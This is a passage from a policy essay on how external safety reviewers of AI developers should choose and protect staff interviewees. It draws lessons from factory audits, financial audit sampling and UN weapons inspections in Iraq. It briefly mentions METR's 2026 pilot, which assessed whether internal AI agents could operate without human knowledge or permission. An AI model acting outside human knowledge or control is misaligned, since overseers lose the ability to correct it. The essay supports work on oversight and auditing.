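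The experiment changed who picked the auditor, who paid, and how the auditor's work was checked and rewarded. It therefore supports paying AI reviewers from a common fund and assigning them independently. But the auditors were measuring smoke and waste water, so the experiment did not test whether the developer or the reviewer should choose which staff to interview. It also made all the changes together, so its results don't show how much each one contributed.

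The repeat measurements support having a second reviewer interview some staff independently, as the NRC's assessors do, though people's accounts vary more than smoke readings do.

### Signs of preparation

Sedex's *SMETA 7.0 Issue Titles* (2024) lists coaching workers and hiding workers among the breaches an auditor can record, but the auditor needs evidence. Most signs of preparation also have an innocent explanation, which the reviewer can often check by talking to someone else or looking at a record.

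| Sign | Innocent explanation | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Several people use the same unusual phrases | They all work from the same document | Interview someone who left the team before the review began |
| Interviewees already know the questions | Colleagues talked, or the reviewer sent out a list of topics | See whether the first person interviewed knew them too |
| Many of the people drawn are away | The team took a holiday after a release | Compare the dates of leave requests with the date the company learned of the visit |
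| An interviewee cannot describe routine work | The person is new or does a different part of the job | Look for the person's name in test logs from the period |
| Someone mentions a colleague who is not on the staff list | The colleague is a contractor or has just joined | Compare the list with payroll and active computer accounts |
| Nobody reports any difficulty | The work went well | Interview the people behind cancelled or failed test runs |

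Some briefing is legitimate. Sedex encourages factories to tell workers what an audit is for and that interviews are confidential, usually using material from the auditing firm. A safety reviewer could likewise write the message that the AI developer's staff receive. Any further instructions from the developer would then be easier to recognise, and the reviewer could ask to see them.

A single sign of coaching should only modestly raise the reviewer's suspicion. Suppose the reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that managers coached a team, and that matching phrases turn up in 80% of coached teams and 40% of others. Hearing matching phrases raises the chance to 33%. A second, unrelated sign of the same strength would raise it to 50%, but a second sign with the same cause as the first would raise it less. For example, members of a team that has just finished a release may take leave together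 because they are tired, and use the same phrases because they have just written a report together.

Absences are easier to judge because the reviewer can compare them with a normal rate. If 5% of staff are away on a typical day and the reviewer draws six people from one team that morning, three or more would be away by chance only about one time in 450. A team holiday could still explain the absences, and the calendar would show when people booked it.

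### How AI researchers compare with factory workers

Researchers at leading AI developers have far more freedom than garment workers. Many have savings and could quickly find another job, and some are so well known that firing them would be awkward for the company. They also understand the safety claim well enough to notice when an official answer is wrong. A developer would find it hard to make them recite a false script, and trying would be risky because any of them could publish it.

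In one respect, an AI developer can hide employees from a reviewer more easily than a factory can hide underage workers from an auditor. The factory has to find somewhere to put the workers during the audit, but an engineer can work from home for a week without anyone finding it strange. The developer could also move someone to another project before the review, which would look like an ordinary reorganisation.

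Researchers may also receive much of their pay in shares, so an unfavourable review that delayed a release or a stock market listing could cost them and all their colleagues a great deal of money. The garment worker who feared for her colleagues' jobs faced a similar choice with much more at stake. Some researchers also need their employer to sponsor their visa. In the United States, a worker on an H-1B visa who loses a job generally has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor or leave. The field is also small, so someone known for talking to outsiders may worry about their next job as well as their current one.

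Reprisals at an AI developer are likely to be subtler than in a factory. A manager might give an engineer duller work or leave her out of meetings, and she could not prove why. SMETA auditors leave a phone number with every worker they interview so that workers can report intimidation later. A safety reviewer could do the same. The reviewer could also contact every interviewee again after a few months, because contacting only those who had raised concerns could reveal them to the developer.

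Interviews away from the office would also help, though staff could not bring confidential documents. A rented meeting room or the reviewer's own office would stop colleagues from seeing who went in. The developer would have to agree in advance that staff may discuss confidential work there.

Contractors may need this protection most. Those who write test questions or grade a model's answers often work through an agency, without shares or a public reputation, and may lose the work because nobody renews their contract. Their position is most like that of factory workers, and Sedex counts agency workers when it sets the sample size.

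## Access terms, refusals and replacements

A reviewer may choose the right engineer and still be unable to interview her. The developer may say that her work falls outside the review, her manager may delay the invitation, or she may decline, whether because she worries that talking would breach her contract or because she simply doesn't want to. An agreement signed before the review starts can remove most of these obstacles, and a procedure for refusals can limit the damage from the rest.

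Safety reviewers have no standard access agreement to copy. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers usually grant access to unpublished information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and developers can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

### What the agreement should contain

Seven terms matter most for the choice of interviewees. Each is easy to weaken with vague wording.

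| Term | What the developer agrees to | What vaguer wording would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Staff list | To supply the names of everyone who worked on anything in scope, including contractors and people who have left | Listing only one "relevant" department |
| Right to name people | To let the reviewer ask for anyone on the list | Rejecting names one by one for business reasons |
| Direct contact | To let the reviewer write to people without going through a manager | Routing every invitation through a liaison |
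| Short notice | To let the reviewer choose some interviewees a day or less ahead | Asking for two weeks' notice each time |
| Release from confidentiality | To let staff discuss confidential work with the reviewer, apart from listed subjects | Leaving each employee to guess what her contract permits |
| No reprisal | Not to punish anyone for talking or for refusing, and not to ask who talked | Pointing to a general policy that staff do not trust |
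| Publication | To let the reviewer publish how it chose people and how many it met | Redacting the fact that interviews did not happen |

A developer will usually want to exclude some people, such as those on a secret project. It should list the number of people excluded and the reason in writing before the reviewer draws any names. If it can add exclusions after seeing the names, it has a veto over who is interviewed. Twelve exclusions out of 400 staff might be harmless if all 12 work on an unrelated product, but not if they include half the people who ran the biology tests.

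The release from confidentiality should be a document that employees can keep, signed by someone with the authority to give it. An engineer who has seen only a Slack message may reasonably doubt that it overrides her contract. Anthropic's September 2026 agreement with METR, for example, permits staff to share confidential information. The release should also cover former staff, who may have signed separate agreements when they left, and outside organisations. During its 2025 review, METR received permission to talk to Apollo Research, another evaluator, about what Apollo saw when testing an early version of Claude Opus 4.

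A promise not to retaliate against employees who talk to the reviewer is harder to enforce. An employee is not a party to the agreement between the developer and the reviewer, so she may be unable to rely on it in a dispute. The developer should therefore make the same promise directly to its staff. It should also promise not to try to find out who talked. Compliance with this second promise is easier to check than a manager's motives, because a manager breaks it by asking an engineer whether she met the reviewer.

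Short notice helps only if the reviewer's choices stay secret until the invitation is sent. The nuclear inspection rule against announcing an inspector's arrival could be adapted to prevent a liaison who learns a name from passing it on.

The reviewer should have the right, agreed from the start, to publish how many people it chose to interview, how many it met and how many it was refused, even if the developer can redact other material. In its pilot assessment of early 2026, METR let companies redact any non-public information about themselves, and noted a redaction only if it judged the material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Under such a term, a company could presumably redact the fact that it had blocked an interview.

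### When a chosen person does not take part

Interviews work better when people can decline them. If a developer orders its staff to attend, it will know who is going, and an engineer who comes because her manager told her to is unlikely to say much. A reviewer should therefore expect some refusals and decide in advance how to treat them.

Financial auditors have the same problem when a record they selected is missing. FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), the UK edition of the international sampling standard, lets them replace an item only if the planned check does not apply to it. It gives the example of a cancelled cheque selected during a check that each payment was authorised. If the company cancelled the cheque properly, there was no payment to authorise, and the auditor can examine another one. If the check does apply but the auditor cannot carry it out, perhaps because the company has lost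 the paperwork, the auditor must try a suitable alternative. If no alternative works, the auditor must count the item as a failure.

The reviewer can replace an engineer who joined the company after the tests ended without affecting the findings, because she has nothing to say about the tests. An engineer who ran the tests but refuses to talk may have information that would affect the findings. The reviewer can offer her a later date or a phone call, or look for a former colleague who did the same work. If none of this works, the reviewer should consider how the findings would change if she had reported a problem.

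This doesn't mean accusing her of hiding one. The rule only stops the reviewer from treating a missing answer as a reassuring answer.

Under PCAOB rules, auditors can leave missing items unexamined if counting them all as errors would not change the conclusion. If it would, they should consider other checks. The same test can be applied to interview refusals. Suppose a reviewer draws ten evaluation engineers to find out whether most of them had enough time. Eight take part, one of them says she was rushed, and two refuse. Counting both refusals as complaints brings the total to three of ten, so the reviewer can still conclude that most of the sample had enough time.

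Refusals matter more if the reviewer wants to conclude that nobody skipped a test. If eight people say they know of no skipped tests and two refuse to be interviewed, counting the refusals as reports of skipped tests raises the number of reports from zero to two. Even one refusal can put such a claim in doubt. Safety claims often take this form, so reviewers of AI developers have more reason to worry about refusals than someone running an ordinary staff survey.

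Replacing people who refuse interviews without reporting the refusals can hide a problem completely. Suppose eight members of a 40-person team know about skipped tests and would all refuse an interview, while the other 32 know nothing and would all accept. A reviewer who picks people at random and replaces each refusal until six have accepted will always interview six people who know nothing. But in about three cases out of four, at least one person will have refused, and the average is about 1.5 refusals. If the report mentions only the six interviews, its readers miss the one sign that something might be wrong.

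A workable procedure has five steps:

1. Before sending any invitations, the reviewer draws a reserve list for each stratum by the same random method and puts the names in order. The developer does not see this list, because it could otherwise discourage people from taking part until a name it liked came up.
2. The reviewer invites each chosen person directly, offers several dates, and sets a deadline.
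3. If someone does not take part, the reviewer asks for a reason but does not press for one. If the reason comes from a manager, the reviewer records that the manager gave it.
4. The reviewer invites the next person on the reserve list. The developer cannot name a substitute.
5. The reviewer keeps the original refusal in the published count, even if the replacement interview goes well.

The reserve list keeps up the number of interviews, but it can't recover what the person originally selected would have said, which is why the fifth step is included.

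The right length for the list depends on how many people decline. If one person in five declines, two reserves for every five places give the reviewer about an 85% chance of filling all five, and three reserves give about a 94% chance.

Developers will often offer a substitute in good faith. If an engineer is on leave, the company may suggest her manager, who knows the project and is available. The reviewer can accept the meeting, but should count the manager as one of the developer's nominees and still invite the next person on the reserve list.

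A reserve list is no use for replacing people the reviewer chose by name. If the analyst who looked after the test machines refuses an interview, a randomly chosen colleague in security may never have worked on them. The reviewer should look for whoever covered her shifts, approved her changes or had the job before her. If nobody else knows and the records do not settle the question, the report should state which part of the claim the reviewer could not check. It should not add that someone refused to discuss it, because the company would know who.

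The table shows how a reviewer might publish the results of the 25-interview plan for a developer with 400 technical staff.

| | Chosen by name | Random, evaluations | Random, other groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choices | 6 | 6 | 13 | 25 |
| Interviewed | 5 | 4 | 11 | 20 |
| Had no connection with the period under review | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Refused | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Unavailable before the deadline | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
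| Interviewed from the reserve list | – | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Total interviews | 5 | 6 | 13 | 24 |

The reviewer failed to reach four people who should have been interviewed, although the total of 24 interviews out of a planned 25 makes the review look almost complete. Both refusals came from the evaluation team, whose work the claim is about. That could easily be a coincidence, but the FRC standard notes that auditors who find errors with something in common, such as a location or a period, may decide to examine every item that shares it. A safety reviewer could similarly invite everyone else who worked on the same tests as the two people who refused.

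The PCAOB also tells auditors to consider whether the reasons for missing items affect their view of fraud risk or of management's integrity. A reviewer should worry if two engineers accept interviews and then both withdraw on the same afternoon, after a team meeting, but not much if they are away on holidays they booked in spring.

### Hiding one interviewee among many

Some people refuse because they expect their managers to work out what they said. Interviewing more people than the findings require makes it harder for managers to do that, as long as the extra interviewees could have known the same things.

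Suppose eight engineers know that the team dropped two tests, the published review mentions this, and the company knows whom the reviewer interviewed. If the reviewer interviewed only one of the eight, the company knows who talked. If the reviewer interviewed all eight, a manager with no other information has a one in eight chance of guessing the source. Interviewing twenty more people in the legal department would not have made the source harder to identify, because nobody there could have been the source.

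Random selection itself gives interviewees some cover, because they can truthfully say they were picked at random. A reviewer who wants to interview a particular engineer can use this by also drawing five people at random from the engineer's team. If the developer has to see the names, it gets a single list of six that doesn't show which person the reviewer chose. The published report can still give the number of people chosen by name across the whole company.

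The protection is weaker than it appears, because managers rarely suspect everyone equally. If one of the eight engineers has complained before, and her manager thinks she is four times as likely to have talked as each of the others, the manager will put the chance that she was the source at 36% instead of 12.5%. She may suffer for it even if someone else talked.

A report can also undermine an interviewee's anonymity by attributing two statements to the same person. If eight people knew about the dropped tests, five knew about a faulty scoring program, and only two knew about both, attributing both facts to the same unnamed engineer narrows the possible sources to two. Reviewers should attribute each fact separately, or to "staff".

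If two interviews would have been enough to establish the facts, meeting all eight engineers for 45 minutes each takes another four and a half hours of staff time. It also uses six of the 25 interviews in the plan, which the reviewer could have spent on post-training or security. The reviewer can't save time by shortening the extra interviews, because an engineer who stayed for 45 minutes when others left after ten would stand out.

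The extra interviews test the first engineer's account, but they also spread suspicion to seven people who may have said nothing and let more of the team know what the reviewer is asking about. They are worth doing when a fact is serious, few people know it, and no document contains it. A reviewer can skip them for routine facts about how a test works.

### When the law gave inspectors the choice

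Arms inspectors in Iraq had an unusually strong legal right to choose whom they interviewed. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1441*, adopted unanimously on 8 November 2002, set the terms for inspecting Iraq's suspected chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. The IAEA handled the nuclear inspections, and UNMOVIC, a UN commission led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, handled the chemical and biological ones.

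The UN Security Council decided that Iraq must give both inspection bodies "immediate, unimpeded, unrestricted, and private access" to anyone they wished to interview, in a manner or place of the inspectors' choosing. The inspection terms, as reproduced in the University of Texas' *The Politics of Oil*, also gave inspectors the right to the names of all current and former workers on the weapons programmes. The equivalent for a safety reviewer would be the full staff list, the right to choose anyone on it for interview, and private meetings.

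The UN inspectors in Iraq got very few private interviews. In January 2003, Blix told the Security Council that his inspectors had asked to question 11 people. All 11 would speak only at the Iraqi government's monitoring directorate or with an Iraqi official present, according to UN News' *Iraq cooperating but needs to do more on 'substance'* (2003). UN News' *Planned interview with Iraqi cancelled as inspections continue, UN says* describes a man who came to a hotel for a private interview but brought an official and insisted on having a witness. By then the inspectors had requested 13 private interviews and held none. Requests later reached 28, and according to a text published by Scoop, at least at first nobody agreed to meet the inspectors in Baghdad without observers.

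Blix reported on 7 March, in a statement published by the UN, that 10 of the 38 people asked so far had accepted private interviews on the inspectors' terms, seven of them in the past week. By then the Iraqi side seemed to be encouraging interviewees not to ask for an official or a tape recorder in the room. A US-led invasion was less than two weeks away, so the government had a strong reason to look cooperative.

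The resolution placed duties on the Iraqi state, but each scientist still had to decide whether to meet the inspectors alone and then go on living under the same government. In January, Iraq had promised only to "encourage" people to accept. The late rise in acceptances suggests that scientists were responding more to what their government seemed to want than to the resolution, which had not changed since November. Staff at an AI developer have far less to fear, but they too will look for signs of what the company wants. A short message from the chief executive telling staff they may talk freely could produce more interviews than a well-drafted clause they have not read.

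A government or company that can persuade people to attend interviews may also be able to influence what they say. Blix warned that it was difficult to rule out such influence anywhere inside Iraq, and said he would soon request interviews abroad. He still considered the interviews useful.

The refusals were poor evidence for or against hidden weapons, because fear of the government would explain the refusals equally well in either case. After the invasion, search teams found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons.

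Refusals are informative only if people refuse more often when there is something to hide. Suppose that 10% of a developer's staff normally decline interviews, but 30% would decline if their team had skipped important tests. If three of ten people decline independently of each other, a reviewer who initially saw a 20% chance that tests were skipped should raise that to about 54%. Nobody yet knows what refusal rate is normal at an AI developer. This is another reason to publish refusal counts, since after several reviews, reviewers would have earlier counts to compare new ones with.

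The resolution also offered too narrow a range of penalties. Any failure by Iraq to cooperate fully would be a "further material breach" for the Council to assess, which was a very heavy response to one scientist refusing to be interviewed without his minder. A reviewer or regulator needs smaller penalties that it would be willing to use. The simplest is to withhold a favourable conclusion on whichever part of the claim the missing interviews were meant to check.

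A law that requires AI developers to hire an auditor, like the one in Illinois, does not by itself give the auditor the power to choose whom to question. Without that power, the auditor has to negotiate for it with the company under audit. To settle the matter, a law would need to entitle the auditor to a complete list of names and private meetings with anyone on it, set a proportionate penalty for obstruction, and protect the employees. The Iraqi case suggests that protecting employees matters at least as much as the other provisions.

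### Access that a developer can withdraw

Where no law lets reviewers choose whom they interview, they depend on what the developer will offer. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), its member companies bring in outside assessors "where appropriate" and at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) calls independent assessments critical and refers to "inviting external experts" to test its models. In both documents, the company decides when a review happens.

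In a pilot from 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR assessed whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of unpublished information. They had no right to approve the final public report, although METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments. This was an improvement, because METR had needed approval for some earlier reports.

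Each company could "exit silently", for any reason, until it approved the non-public information about itself that METR wanted to include. Readers would therefore not know if a fifth company had started the pilot and left.

When a developer leaves a review before publication and nobody reports it, the public record is distorted in the same way as by an unreported refusal. Suppose 30 developers begin reviews and ten of them (33%) have a serious problem. Five of those ten leave before publication, along with two of the other 20. Only five of the remaining 23 (22%) have a serious problem, so the published reviews make the industry look safer than it is. Among the seven that left, five (71%) have one. Companies want to be able to leave quietly because readers who knew they had left would have good reason to ask why.

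The option can affect a review even if nobody uses it, because it adds to the pressure on a reviewer to keep the company happy. As in its later report on OpenAI, METR says this pressure affected its judgement, here in designing the pilot and in smaller decisions. It set a "relatively high bar" for contesting redactions, tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies, and in some cases left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR still stands by its conclusions.

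METR defends these concessions by saying they secured more direct access to unpublished information and more editorial independence than earlier outside evaluations had. It regards the pilot as a step towards a process that others can repeat. On this view, a reviewer who had demanded a free choice of interviewees and a public record of withdrawals in February 2026 might have got no models, data or interviews. The companies had no obligation to take part, and METR had no template to point to.

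The opposing view is that a review on these terms cannot hold a developer to account, however good the reviewer is. One reader wrote in a comment on METR's summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." If so, the company can always get its way on the points it cares about most, which are likely to include the interviews that would embarrass it. The public may still take the review as a sign that outsiders have checked everything.

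Events since the pilot give each side some support. After the Hugging Face attack in July, METR publicly called for independent investigations of serious incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted investigators to be able to interview staff, run the models involved and examine training data, and it thought a full investigation could take weeks or months. Both companies still cooperated, with OpenAI letting METR in that month and Anthropic agreeing in September to allow access to its employees. But METR had only six days on site at OpenAI and could examine only dates the company had set, and both companies were under public pressure they would not face in an ordinary year. Reviewers got closer to the staff during 2026, but the public still saw only what the companies allowed. Anthropic, for example, later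 removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about AI-driven research.

Fear of losing access is a good reason to compromise on terms that burden a developer heavily, such as long interviews before a release or open discussion of training methods, but not to give up terms the developer can easily meet. For example, a developer reveals no secrets by letting the reviewer draw the reserve list or publish that it chose 25 people and met 20 of them. If a company would abandon a review over those two terms, the review would probably have been worth little.

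A reviewer could make a similar compromise on withdrawals by publishing the number of companies that started without naming those that left. Some companies might still object, because there are so few leading developers that outsiders would probably guess which ones left. But if five companies started and four appear in the report, readers would at least know that the four were not the whole group.

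Reviewers could negotiate more firmly if companies had something to lose by withdrawing from a review. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement, partly to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and suggest that governments require audits from developers that want public contracts. If the standard terms included the reviewer's right to choose interviewees, a developer could not avoid that condition by changing reviewers, and it could lose government business if it withdrew.
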